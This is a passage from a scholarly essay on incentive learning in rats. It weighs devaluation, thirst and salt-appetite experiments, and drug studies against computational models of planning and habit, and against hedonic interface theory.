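Computational neuroscientists have studied re-tasting for more than two decades. *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan, 2001) starts from an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats had to perform two actions in a row to get a food pellet. The researchers then tested some of the rats after letting them eat their fill of ordinary food. These rats performed the second action less often than hungry rats did, but the first just as often. They cut back on the first action only if they had previously eaten some of the pellets while full.

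At the time, the standard reinforcement-learning account of the brain was model-free. Dayan argued that these results showed it was incomplete, so he proposed two routes from bodily need to behaviour. A hard-wired evaluator responds immediately to changes in need and controls the action nearest the food. Earlier actions in the chain depend partly on a successor representation, a stored record of the states each action usually leads to, which the model combines with a learned value for the reward. When a rat eats the pellets while full, that learned value falls, and so does the value of the first action.

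In Dayan's simulation, an action brought a reward three steps later with a probability of 0.9. The action was sensitive to re-tasting from roughly the 25th round of training to the 75th and then became habitual. The model has the main structure of hedonic interface theory, but its equations contain no term for conscious feeling. Dayan described the model as incomplete and said it needed testing in richer environments.

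The best-known model of planning and habit came four years later, from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They wanted to explain why a brain would have both kinds of control and how it should settle disagreements between them. They represent a rat's task as a tree of possible situations, or states. A rat that presses the lever and then goes to the food tray gets food, and a rat that goes to the tray first gets nothing. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is:

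Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and "max" means the agent will take the best action available when it gets there. The value of a state at the end of the tree is the probability that its outcome is rewarding. The formula extends the planner's calculation to a sequence of actions.

One controller, which Daw and colleagues link to the prefrontal cortex, calculates these values afresh by searching the tree. The other, which they link to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, stores, or "caches", a value for each action. Searching makes better use of limited experience, because a new fact immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it, whereas cached values update one step back at a time. But searching takes time and memory, and Daw and colleagues assume that every step adds some error. Each controller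 tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, measured as the variance across possible values, and for each action the rat relies on the controller whose estimate is less uncertain.

In Daw and colleagues' simulations of a single lever, the tree's estimates were more certain than the cache's early in training. With further practice, the cache's estimates became more certain for the lever press, which is one step further from the food than going to the tray. Lever pressing then stopped responding to devaluation, as it did in Adams's overtrained rats, while visits to the tray remained sensitive. When the simulated rats had two actions that earned two different foods, they had less experience with each, and the tree continued to control both. This agrees with Colwill and Rescorla's finding that extensively trained rats remained sensitive to devaluation. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the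 broad pattern of results and did not fit the model closely to the data.

In this model, both controllers can learn that having a devalued food is worth less once the animal eats it, but only the tree uses this new value to evaluate the earlier lever press. The two controllers therefore differ in the same way as the learning planner and the model-free agent. However, Daw and colleagues suggest that the tree already has some information about the food's new value, and that tasting the food again makes its estimate more certain, which lets it take over from the cache. They predict that if a lesion disabled the cache, the animal would no longer need to taste the food again. Hedonic interface theory and the learning planner both predict that it still would, because in both the goal-directed system has the wrong value until the animal tastes the food.

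Daw and colleagues' explanation is hard to apply to the experiment with one illness. Those rats had only one training session, and the simulated tree is normally the more certain controller early in training. Perhaps the illness makes the tree much less certain about the sugar water, but the account would need to add this assumption. It is also unclear how a rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty could already have information about its value in that state. The learning planner, with its out-of-date reward model, seems the stronger rival to hedonic interface theory.

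### "Liking" as a first guess

In hedonic interface theory, hedonic reactions serve to tie goals to bodily needs. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes instead that they provide an early estimate of a food's value. An animal's survival depends on how nutritious its food is, but the effects of digestion take a long time to appear. By then the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to tell which of them led to the benefit. Taste is immediate, and it can indicate nutrition before digestion begins. For instance, sweet foods usually contain sugar.

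The mathematics builds on temporal-difference learning, a model-free method for predicting reward over a series of states. The value V of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from then on. At each step the agent calculates a prediction error, δ, and uses it to correct the value of the state it has just left:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

If the next state is better than expected, the error is positive and the earlier state gains value. News of a reward therefore spreads backwards, but slowly. Dayan's remedy is a technique from computer science called potential-based shaping, which adds a preliminary estimate φ of how good each state is:

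δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Suppose φ is 0 before the animal eats and rises to 1 when it tastes something sweet. The increase immediately makes the error positive, so whatever led to the food gains value. When digestion delivers its reward of 1, φ returns to 0, and the decrease cancels the reward so that the animal does not count the same benefit twice. If there is no nourishment, the decrease makes the error negative. Only changes in φ enter the equation, so they add up to zero over a full cycle. A wrong first guess can slow learning or temporarily mislead it, but it does not change the agent's eventual predictions. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that the processes behind "wanting" later repay.

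In his simulation, food arrives on 30 per cent of trials and ten steps later yields a reward of 1, so the starting state is worth 0.3. The agent learned this value much faster with shaping than without. When φ faded before digestion finished, the learned value rose quickly at first, dipped between about the 200th and 400th trials, and then recovered.

Another simulation varied sweetness and nourishment separately. A nourishing food with no sweetness slowly gained a high value. A very sweet food with no nourishment gained value quickly and then lost all of it. A moderately sweet and moderately nourishing food quickly gained its proper value and kept it. Dayan knew of no experiment that had made exactly this comparison, so these results are predictions. Researchers could test them by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach, a method they already use to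 separate taste from nutrition.

Dayan distinguishes "liking" in this technical sense from what people say they enjoy, so his account offers a possible function for hedonic reactions without assuming that anyone feels them. This weakens the argument that only hedonic interface theory gives "liking" a function. But the two functions are compatible, since one reaction could both speed up the learning of predictions and set the values of goals. The simulations cover reward prediction but not choice between actions, so they do not model the re-tasting experiments.

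Dayan briefly discusses incentive learning. He suggests that when illness turns an animal against a flavour, the change in "liking" could inform a model-based system about which goals are worth pursuing. He sees a limit to this, because when a flavour reliably comes with nourishment, animals come to "want" it much more, but their "liking" changes comparatively little. If "liking" alone set goal values, the model-based system would lack much of what the animal had learned about the food. Dayan leaves open whether the value behind "wanting" can also reach that system.

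### Whether a planner belongs with the reflexes

Dickinson and Balleine class reinforcement learning with reflexes. They argue that a machine that learns as Thorndike described acquires only "a compulsion to press whenever it sees the lever", so tasting the sugar water elsewhere would not change its behaviour.

They are right about model-free agents, as the first row of the table shows, but not about reinforcement learning as a whole, because a model-based agent would pass the devaluation test. Daw and colleagues cite the same textbook for model-based methods that Dickinson and Balleine cite for reinforcement learning.

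By Dickinson and Balleine's own standards, the learning planner belongs with the cognitive system, because it combines a prediction about what pressing will bring with a value for that outcome, and its choice makes sense in light of both. They could still call it a reflex machine because it is a mechanism, but the computer program to which they compare the cognitive system also runs on entirely mechanical hardware.

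This need not trouble them much, because they already accept that evolution could have linked needs to goals with something like a pressure sensor. The planner is a worked example of such a link, which operates only on contact, while the stored value continues to guide action after the reaction has passed.

The design still takes the reward signal for granted. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, notes that either a designer or biology has to specify an agent's reward function in advance. In an animal, biology has to do this because, as Dayan points out, the environment does not determine the value even of food and water. Dayan describes a proposal by Keramati and Gutkin in which the body has an ideal level for each important variable, such as its water content. An event is rewarding if it brings the body closer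 to those levels and punishing if it moves the body further from them. This would explain why sugar water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

Something in the rat's brain must turn a taste and a bodily state into a signal that its planning system can use. Measuring how often a rat presses a lever will not show whether the rat feels that signal, because a signal of −6 would lower the goal value by the same amount whether or not the rat felt it.

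## Whether animals must experience an outcome again before its new value counts

Hedonic interface theory and the learning planner both depend on incentive learning. If a rat could tell as soon as it became thirsty that sugar water was now worth more, it would never act on an outdated goal value, and neither felt affect nor a reward signal would have anything to correct. The experiment with one illness is evidence for incentive learning, but it used only one kind of change and one drink.

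The idea is older than either theory. As Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) recount in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Tolman argued in 1949 that an animal learns what a food is worth in a given state of need by eating it in that state. Clark Hull, whose theory was the main alternative, thought that need acted on behaviour directly, so a rat should press a lever less as soon as it is less hungry.

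### Shifts in hunger and thirst

In 1992 Balleine tested these ideas by changing how hungry rats were after training. The rats learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry, and half of them had earlier eaten the pellets while full. After the last session, he let half of each group eat freely and kept the others without food for 22.5 hours a day. In the extinction test, the full rats pressed as much as the hungry rats unless they had eaten the pellets while full before, in which case they pressed less. Balleine found the same pattern with a starchy solution called maltodextrin.

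The opposite shift also had no immediate effect. Rats trained to press while well fed did not press more when Balleine first tested them hungry. Burton and Balleine report that rats adjust in either direction only after eating the food in the new state. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* repeated the shift from hungry to full, letting some rats eat pellets while full between training and test, and found the same result.

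Lopez and colleagues then tried different levels of thirst. They ran the same experiment twice with 16 rats each time, once with lemon-flavoured maltodextrin and once with sugar water that quinine had made slightly bitter. For six days, the rats were thirsty one day and had free access to water the next. Half drank the solution on their thirsty days and half on the other days. All the rats then learned to press a lever for it while thirsty. Before the extinction test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. Lopez and colleagues combined the two sets of results and compared each group's presses in the test with its presses in the last training session:

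| State when rats first drank the solution | State in the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |

Only the rats in the top row were not thirsty during the test and already knew what the solution was like in that state. They pressed reliably less than the other three groups. The group at 107 per cent pressed more than the thirsty rats, but each group had only eight rats and the difference was not statistically significant. When pressing earned the solution again, the two groups that were not thirsty pressed at 71 and 77 per cent of their earlier level, against 96 and 85 per cent for the thirsty groups. Both had presumably found the solution less rewarding once they were drinking it.

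In this experiment and in Balleine's, the rats' important contact with the food came before they had learned to press. Rats therefore do not need to taste a food after its value changes if they have already tasted it in the same bodily state. The learning planner behaves this way if it keeps a separate estimate of each food's value for each state.

In a further experiment with 36 rats, Lopez and colleagues checked that the effect depended on what each action earned. Pressing a lever earned one solution and pulling a chain earned the other. Each rat had drunk one solution while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. In a test after they had drunk freely, the rats cut back more on the action that had earned the solution they had drunk while not thirsty. The rats had received both solutions in the same chamber, so if their reaction to the chamber had changed, it would have affected both actions.

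Dickinson and Dawson switched rats from hunger to thirst in experiments published in 1988 and 1989. While hungry, the rats worked for sugar water with one action and for dry pellets with another. The researchers then made them thirsty and gave them an extinction test. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not, but the rats favoured the sugar-water action only if they had already had both rewards while thirsty, in sessions without the lever or chain.

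The shift from thirst to hunger gives a different result. Rats that had worked for sugar water and salt water while thirsty, once made hungry, immediately favoured the action that earned sugar water. Thirsty rats eat less dry food, so these rats may have been somewhat hungry during training and may have learned then what sugar is worth to a hungry rat. If that explanation is wrong, the shift from thirst to hunger is a real exception.

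Burton and Balleine say that contact with the food is also necessary when a rat fills up on one particular food, and cite Balleine and Dickinson's 1998 experiment with two flavoured drinks. The usual procedure cannot show this by itself, because a rat that drinks a solution for an hour keeps tasting it as it loses interest. The repeated illnesses in the 1981 devaluation experiment also involved re-tasting.

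They extend the claim beyond food and water, citing experiments on warmth, sex and drugs. In each case, they report, an animal has to experience the outcome in its new condition before it changes how hard it works for it. If this is right, incentive learning is not specific to taste, and feeling ill in withdrawal would not by itself make an animal work harder for a drug. The animal would first have to take the drug during withdrawal and find that it brings relief.

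Most of these results come from moderately trained rats. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, eating the pellets on a full stomach had less effect on rats that had trained for longer, as expected if pressing had become a habit. But in a final experiment, well-trained rats that ate more of the pellets while full did press less, so they must have kept some goal-directed control.

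### The last step before the food

Balleine's 1992 experiment also contained the first serious exception. To reach the pellets, his rats had to push through a flap, and he recorded how often they did so. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, discusses the result in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Rats that had trained hungry and never eaten the pellets while full kept pressing the lever when full, but did not go through the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but went through the flap often. Within a single session, a rat's lever pressing reflected the pellets' old value while its use of the flap reflected their new one.

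The smell of food behind the flap might have caused this, so Balleine, Garner, Gonzalez and Dickinson removed the flap and trained rats to perform two actions in order. In this 1995 experiment, which Dayan later modelled, the rats had to taste the food again before the first action changed, but not before the second did. The team also found that without a flap, ordinary lever pressing responded at once to a change in hunger. Whether an action requires renewed contact with the food therefore depends on its place in the sequence, and lever pressing requires it in some cases but not in others.

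This finding gave Balleine and Dickinson a reply to Robert Rescorla, whose 1992 and 1994 experiments are the most direct challenge to incentive learning. Rescorla trained hungry rats to earn pellets and sugar water, one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. He then made them ill once after they consumed one of the foods. In the extinction test, the rats performed the action that had earned that food less often, although they had not tasted it since the illness. Rescorla's apparatus had no flap, so pressing and pulling were the last things the rats did before approaching the food.

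Balleine and colleagues tested this reply in their 2005 study. Sixteen thirsty rats spent 15 sessions learning to perform two actions in a fixed order to earn water. Half had to use the lever first and half the chain. In one further session, the sequence earned sugar water instead. Lithium then made half the rats ill immediately after the session and the other half ill six hours later. None tasted sugar water again before the extinction test. In that test, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others but the first action just as often.

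In another experiment, 16 new rats learned the sequence, and all fell ill right after the sugar-water session. The next day, with the lever and chain removed, half of them received 30 small amounts of sugar water and the other half received plain water. In the test, the rats that had re-tasted the sugar water performed the first action less than the other group, but the groups did not differ on the second action. When the sequence later earned sugar water again, both groups quickly gave up both actions. The aversion was therefore equally strong in both groups, so the extra tasting had not simply strengthened it.

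These results make Rescorla's findings less surprising, but they do not explain why the last action differs. Balleine and colleagues prefer a two-process explanation. A rat usually sees the lever or chain just before the food arrives, so the sight of it comes to signal that food and makes the rat more eager to act. Illness removes this extra eagerness even if the rat does not taste the food again. Actions earlier in the sequence are too far from the food to gain this eagerness, so they depend on goal value alone.

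Independent evidence supports two processes. Corbit and Balleine found in 2003 that playing a signal for food increased the second action in a sequence but not the first. In earlier work with Muir, they damaged different parts of the rat's nucleus accumbens, a region at the base of the forebrain. Damage to its shell stopped signals for food from affecting lever pressing but left rats sensitive to devaluation by satiety. Damage to its core made rats insensitive to this devaluation but left the effect of the signals intact.

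Balleine and colleagues also describe a single-process explanation, which would be worse for hedonic interface theory. The last action might bring to mind the food's most vivid features, while an earlier action brings to mind vaguer ones. A single illness might create an aversion mainly to the vivid features. When the rat tastes the food again, it experiences all the features together, and the aversion spreads to the vaguer ones. On this account, the food loses some of its goal value before the rat can taste it again and feel disgust.

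Another possible explanation, based on Daw and colleagues' model, is that the last action could change immediately because the tree still controls it, while the cache controls the earlier action until re-tasting makes the tree more certain. The original experiment with one illness involved too little training for this explanation, but the rats in 2005 had practised their sequence for 12 or 15 sessions with water. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex, on which habits depend, could test this explanation, since the model predicts that rats would then cut back on the earlier action without re-tasting.

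The two-process explanation also has a drawback. Rescorla's rats chose between two last actions, so it requires the lever to have signalled one food and the chain the other. That is possible, but a sceptic could say the same about Colwill and Rescorla's 1985 experiment, which is among the best evidence that rats act for particular outcomes. Defenders of incentive learning therefore need evidence that signals influenced behaviour, beyond the fact that it changed without re-tasting. They could test rats with a single lever that earns one food when pushed left and another when pushed right, so that the sight of the lever signals both foods equally. If one illness still made rats choose the better direction without re-tasting, Rescorla would be right about goal-directed action.

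### A drink that resembles water

Shipley and Colwill reported another exception in 1996. They repeated the shift from hunger to thirst, but their rats favoured the sugar-water action as soon as they were thirsty. Byrnes says that Dickinson and Balleine noticed Shipley and Colwill had used a weaker sugar solution. When Dickinson and Balleine tried a weaker solution themselves, their rats also adjusted without further tasting.

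Dickinson and Balleine suggested that very dilute sugar water tastes much like water to a rat. Laboratory rats have often drunk water while thirsty, so they may have learned the value of such a drink before the experiment began. This explanation is reasonable, and the learning planner could incorporate it by using its estimate for one drink as a first estimate for a similar one. Byrnes describes the same process in machine learning terms, where training a system on one example also changes its output for similar examples.

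The explanation makes incentive learning harder to disprove, because an adult rat has eaten and drunk in many bodily states and researchers can often find, after the fact, a past experience that resembles the test outcome. They could avoid this by giving the weak solution a strong, unfamiliar flavour. If the drink's similarity to water explains Shipley and Colwill's result, rats should need to taste the flavoured solution while thirsty before they work harder for it. If they work harder for it immediately, without that experience, the explanation is wrong.

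### Salt

Salt poses a different problem, because rats seem to be born able to recognise that they need it. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf found that rats trained to press a lever for salt water pressed more when they later became short of salt, even though salt had never been especially valuable to them.

Dickinson and Nicholas repeated and extended this experiment in 1983. In Byrnes's simplified account, some rats earned salt water by pressing a lever and got plain water for free, while others earned plain water and got salt water for free. Both groups received the two drinks equally often. The researchers then made the rats short of salt and tested them with no drinks available. The need for salt increased pressing, and more so in rats that had tasted more salt water during training. But the rats that had earned salt water did not press more than those that had earned plain water.

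If the rats had been pressing to get salt, only those that had earned salt by pressing should have had a good reason to press. The result suggests that the chamber reminded both groups of salt and made them more active, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on. So this immediate change does not count against incentive learning, because the rats were not acting on a belief about what pressing would bring.

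In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) describe the "Dead Sea salt" experiment, which Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge had published the year before. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a device squirted water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. On the opposite side of the chamber, another lever with a different sound came before a squirt of sugar water. Pressing either lever did nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

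On a later day, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe lack of salt, which these rats had never experienced. They then presented the levers again without any salt or sugar water. From the first presentations, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled the salt lever. They did so more than ten times as much as during training, and the salt lever attracted them almost as strongly as the sugar lever. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and a third lever that had never signalled anything did not change. Some rats licked their lips or paws at the sight of the salt lever, as they would at a pleasant taste.

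A general increase in activity would have changed the rats' responses to the other levers too. Their brain response was similarly specific. In the ventral tegmental area, which sends dopamine to the forebrain, a marker of nerve cell activity rose when a rat both needed salt and saw the lever, but did not rise significantly from the need alone.

Byrnes suggests that the rats may have learned something relevant earlier in life, since they might sometimes have eaten slightly salty food while slightly short of salt. He considers this less likely than an inborn response, and the rats would have had to generalise very broadly from that experience for a liquid three times as salty as seawater to change from repellent to attractive. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a signal for an outcome can change in value before the animal experiences the outcome in its new state. It does not show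 that the rats would have worked to get the salt.

### "Wanting" and goal value

Berridge argues that the salt lever triggered "wanting", a form of motivation that differs from valuing a goal. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) describe "wanting" as something a signal acquires through its association with a reward, which makes the signal attractive and prompts the animal to approach. Unlike acting on a goal's value, this doesn't require the animal to understand that its behaviour will produce an outcome. Berridge (2023) still separates desire from the prediction of an outcome's value.

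In an experiment by Dickinson and Dawson, which Berridge and Robinson discuss, hungry rats learned to work for sugar water with one action and for pellets with another. When the rats were later thirsty, the researchers presented a signal that had previously come before sugar water. The signal increased both actions, including the one that had only ever earned pellets, whereas a signal for pellets increased neither. The effect of the sugar water signal clearly reflected the rats' thirst, but the signal did not direct them to the action that would get them a drink.

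A drug experiment also separates the two processes. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes on dopamine signaling*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Under the drug, a signal for food no longer made the rats approach the food tray or work harder, but incentive learning still occurred. If "wanting" and goal value came from the same process, we would expect the drug to disrupt both.

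Berridge's distinction removes the conflict over salt. A rat nibbling a metal lever that has never delivered anything is unlikely to be following a plan to get salt, and in Dickinson and Nicholas's experiment the rats pressed regardless of what pressing had earned. The distinction also fits the results for the flap, which a rat reaches just before it eats. It fits Rescorla's experiments less well, because the rats cut back on one action and kept up the other. "Wanting" could explain this only if the lever and the chain each triggered it separately, and the experiment with a single two-way lever is still needed to test that.

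The lip-licking raises a separate difficulty. In hedonic interface theory, an animal gives an outcome a new goal value when it perceives the outcome and reacts to it at the same time. Some of the salt-depleted rats seem to have reacted with pleasure to a signal that reminded them of salt, without any salt in their mouths. If a vivid reminder can replace perception, seeing the signal several times might raise the goal value of salt. One could test this with rats that had also learned one action for salt water and another for plain water. If they favoured the salt action only after seeing the signal while short of salt, a hedonic reaction would be enough to update a goal value without contact. If they still needed to taste the salt, contact itself would matter.

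### Why the signal changed and the action did not

It is still unclear why one part of the rat's brain can use a new bodily need immediately while another apparently cannot. Dayan and Berridge suggest that some Pavlovian learning is model-based. A model-free system would have stored only a bad value for the salt lever and kept avoiding the lever until new experience changed that value. The rats' approach therefore shows that they had stored what the lever signalled, an intensely salty taste, and recalculated its value when they needed salt.

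Dayan and Berridge think that in goal-directed action, an animal may value an outcome by remembering earlier experiences of it. These rats had only unpleasant memories of very salty water, so no branch of their planning tree ended in salt that tasted good, and "a new leaf would be required somehow to bud." Tasting the salt again would provide that leaf, but in principle an instruction or a general rule would too, so people could change their goals because of something they were told. This account describes the difference between signals and actions well, but it doesn't really explain why evolution would have given only the response to signals access to the body's present state.

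Byrnes tries to explain this by asking which parts of the brain have which information. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain rules such as "if short of salt, then salt is good". Learned knowledge about levers and drinks is elsewhere, mostly in the cortex and striatum. The innate circuits have no information about levers. They receive information about the future only through simple predictions of bodily reactions, which Byrnes calls "visceral predictions", such as a prediction that a salty taste is about to arrive.

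A change in bodily state can alter behaviour in two ways. In one, the prediction stays the same but the innate circuit responds to it differently. A rat that sees the salt lever expects salt whether or not it needs any, but when it is short of salt, the circuit treats that expectation as good. In the other, the brain uses a learned estimate of how good a thought is, which Byrnes calls a "valence prediction". This estimate can depend on bodily state, so a rat can learn that drinking sugar water is good when it is thirsty, but only by drinking it while thirsty. Byrnes says this learned route basically agrees with hedonic interface theory.

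The crucial assumption is that visceral predictions fade quickly when an outcome is some way off, while valence predictions extend much further ahead. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds and the squirt came as it withdrew. In the thirst experiments, the rat had to press, walk to the tray and push the flap before it drank. Byrnes applies the same idea to Dickinson's holiday in Palermo. When Dickinson was far from the stall, the thought of watermelon did not produce a strong enough prediction of nausea to stop him setting out, but seeing the melons made him feel sick. This explains his sickness at the stall better than the original theory does.

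However, the 2005 experiments suggest that time alone doesn't explain the results. The rats were most likely to perform the second action within a second or two of the first, so both actions usually preceded the sugar water by almost the same amount of time. Yet only the second changed without the rats tasting the sugar water again. Visceral predictions would have to fade extremely fast to produce this difference. Byrnes also mentions distraction and intermediate steps, and an extra step seems the more likely reason. Including these factors makes his account more plausible but less precise, since we have no measure of how much a step should count.

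The accounts differ most clearly about an action that produces its outcome immediately. Suppose a hungry rat learns that pushing a lever left squirts sugar water straight into its mouth and pushing it right squirts a thick, salty broth. The experimenter then makes the rat thirsty and disconnects the lever. Byrnes's account predicts that the rat could favour pushing left at once, provided its innate circuits can tell from the expected tastes which drink relieves thirst, because the drink had followed the push with no delay or extra step. Hedonic interface theory predicts no preference until the rat has tasted both drinks while thirsty. Seeing the lever cannot create a preference, since the lever signals both drinks. Dayan and Berridge would probably also expect no preference before then, but they say only that such planning "may require" re-tasting.

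A delay between the signal and the salt would distinguish Dayan and Berridge's account from Byrnes's. If the salt lever withdrew some time before the squirt, Byrnes would expect it to lose much of its sudden attraction for salt-depleted rats. Dayan and Berridge's account suggests that it should remain attractive as long as it still reminds the rats of salt. Dayan and Berridge also cite evidence that drugs acting on dopamine or opioid systems can make a signal more attractive without a change in need or any new learning. Neither Byrnes's two routes nor hedonic interface theory specifically predicts this effect.

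### Which actions and outcomes still require contact

The case for incentive learning is strongest when an action is at least one step removed from the outcome, the animal has had only moderate practice, and the outcome is unlike anything it has consumed in its present state. Under these conditions, rats that became hungry, full, thirsty or averse to a food did not adjust their actions until they encountered the outcome again.

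The claim that contact is necessary is doubtful for the last action before the food. If signals cause the immediate change in this action, the food's goal value may still be out of date, but the animal's behaviour would not show it. If the goal value itself causes the change, contact is only one way to update that value. Until someone separates these possibilities, the evidence does not support Burton and Balleine's claim for goal-directed actions in general.

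Much of the supporting evidence also comes from Dickinson, Balleine and their collaborators, who reported several of the exceptions themselves. Their groups often had about eight rats, and it is hard to show with so few that a change in need had no effect at all. A rat might adjust slightly before contact with the outcome and much more afterwards. Byrnes thinks this usually happens, and describes the need for re-tasting as a matter of degree.

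A partial adjustment would be a bigger problem for the simplest learning planner than for the general idea of incentive learning. The planner's estimate doesn't change until the next taste, so even a small change before then would require another source of information, such as a similar food or an innate response. Hedonic interface theory could include such a source too, but felt affect would then be one of several influences on goal value. Either account would still have to explain a large change after contact. The experiments in which rats first encountered the food before training show that the explanation has to include a lasting memory of the food's value in that bodily state.

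## Whether pleasure and disgust are what set the value

When a thirsty rat drinks sugar water, it detects a flavour, it likes or dislikes the taste, and its gut absorbs the sugar and water. Any of these events might change the drink's goal value when the rat tastes it again, but hedonic interface theory requires the change to come from the liking or disliking.

The experiment with one illness already counts against the alternatives. The flavour alone did not lower the value, since re-tasting reduced pressing only in rats with an aversion. Digestion is also an unlikely cause, because no injection followed the drink this time. The sugar water was harmless and relieved the rats' thirst, so its effects on the body gave them no reason to want it less. But the rats with an aversion reacted to it differently from the others.

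Hunger is harder to interpret, because food both tastes better to a hungry rat and does it more good. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the rat's reaction to the food without changing the food or the rat's needs, and measure that reaction independently of how hard the rat works for the food.

### Reading a rat's face

The usual measure is taste reactivity, the facial and tongue movements rats make in response to tastes they like or dislike. As *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* explains, the experimenter infuses a solution into the rat's mouth and watches its face and body. Rats typically respond to sugar with rhythmic tongue movements, and they gape and shake their heads at a taste they dislike. Because the rat doesn't have to do anything to get the solution, these movements show its response to the taste separately from how much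 it will do to get it.

Rats accept strong salt water only when they are short of salt, so taste reactivity measures how the rat evaluates the taste in its present state, not just the chemistry of the solution. However, that evaluation may take place quite low in the brain. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* mentions that rats whose forebrain is disconnected from the brainstem still make the expressions typical of sweet tastes, as do babies born without most of the forebrain. The part of the brain that produces these expressions may therefore differ from the part that sets goal values.

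Some experimenters count licks instead. Rats lick faster at a sugar solution when they are hungry, and a sensor on the drinking spout can record this without a tube in the rat's mouth.

### Drugs that change the reaction

The anti-nausea drug ondansetron blocks one type of serotonin receptor. Dickinson and Balleine cite evidence that it reduces the rejection movements rats make to a sweet solution after illness, with no detectable effect on how much they drink. Researchers can therefore use it to weaken the reaction during re-tasting.

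Balleine, Garner and Dickinson reported three experiments with ondansetron in 1995. In the first, the drug weakened a new taste aversion if rats received it before the lithium injection. It also reduced the expression of an existing aversion.

In the other two experiments, thirsty rats had a single session in which they could press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned sugar water and the other salt water. Lithium then made the rats ill. Later they re-tasted both drinks, one after an injection of ondansetron and the other after an injection without it. In the extinction test, they performed more of the action that had earned the drink they re-tasted under ondansetron, whether or not they had ondansetron in their bodies during the test.

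Each rat served as its own comparison, so a general loss of thirst or energy can't explain the preference. The rats were also tested both with and without ondansetron, which rules out a failure to recall what they had learned. Animals sometimes remember what they learned under a drug only when they are under that drug again. If the rats had learned under ondansetron that a drink was bad but could not recall this without it, their preference should have reversed when they were tested on the drug, but it stayed the same.

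A planner with a learned reward model would show the same pattern, so the experiment tests the role of the reaction but not whether rats feel it. It also doesn't rule out that ondansetron prevents rats from learning anything at all about a drink, in which case the drink would keep its old value regardless of what the reaction contributed. A drug that raised a goal's value would be better evidence than one that stopped the value from falling.

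Midazolam, a sedative related to Valium, seems to make food more pleasant, since drugs of this type increase the positive movements that rats make to food. In *Benzodiazepine-induced outcome revaluation and the motivational control of instrumental action in rats*, Balleine, Ball and Dickinson (1994) trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a palatable food, and some of the rats then ate it under midazolam in separate cages. In an extinction test, where pressing earned no food, the drug increased pressing only in rats that had already eaten the food under midazolam. When pressing still earned food, the drug increased it even without that earlier experience, presumably because the rats were now eating the food while drugged.

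One result suggests that midazolam did not simply make the rats hungry. If it had, eating the food under the drug should have taught them what it was worth when they were hungry, but the higher value did not carry over to a test given when they were deprived of food. In another experiment, rats trained while hungry were less hungry afterwards, and midazolam prevented the usual fall in the food's value. Balleine and colleagues concluded that hunger and midazolam act on value through a common process. A change in how good the food tastes is an obvious candidate.

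Unlike the ondansetron result, the midazolam result may hold only while the rats are drugged. Dickinson and Balleine say that the food gained a higher value "at least while in the drug state", so it is unclear whether the rats would have worked harder for it after the drug wore off. Rats may notice midazolam much as they notice hunger, and learn a separate value for food in that state. Ondansetron may have few noticeable effects apart from relieving nausea, which would leave the rats no separate state to learn about.

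The drug experiments make a good case that something about the rat's response to the food sets the food's value. They are weaker evidence about which response it is, because both drugs act throughout the brain and body. In *Contextual conditioning with an illness US is attenuated by the antiemetic ondansetron* (Symonds and Hall, 2000), ondansetron also weakened rats' aversion to a place associated with illness, so the drug evidently reduces the effects of sickness in general. During re-tasting, it may have reduced a learned nausea that causes both the rejection movements and the fall in goal value, without the movements contributing to the fall.

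Foods that rats avoid but do not find disgusting would be a sharper test. One hypothesis is that nausea makes a taste disgusting, whereas other digestive trouble only makes an animal avoid it. According to *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, no study had tested whether problems such as poor digestion of lactose reduce how hard a rat works for a food. If the disgust reaction is what lowers the value, re-tasting such a food should have little effect. A clear drop in pressing would mean a food can lose its value without becoming disgusting.

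### Blocking the pleasure without blocking the learning

Researchers can also change the reaction by acting on specific parts of the brain. Berridge (2009), in *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards*, describes "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre, where opioids amplify the pleasure of a taste. They lie in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two connected regions deep in the forebrain. The brain produces its own opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine. If the pleasure they amplify sets goal values, blocking opioid receptors in the hotspots should stop a rat from learning that a food is worth more when the rat is hungry.

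Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues tested this prediction in *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events* (2009). They compared the hotspots with the basolateral amygdala, which earlier experiments had linked to goal values. Their rats were nearly full during training. Pressing a "seeking" lever brought out a second lever, which delivered sugar solution when pressed. Early actions in a sequence, such as pressing the seeking lever, depend most clearly on incentive learning.

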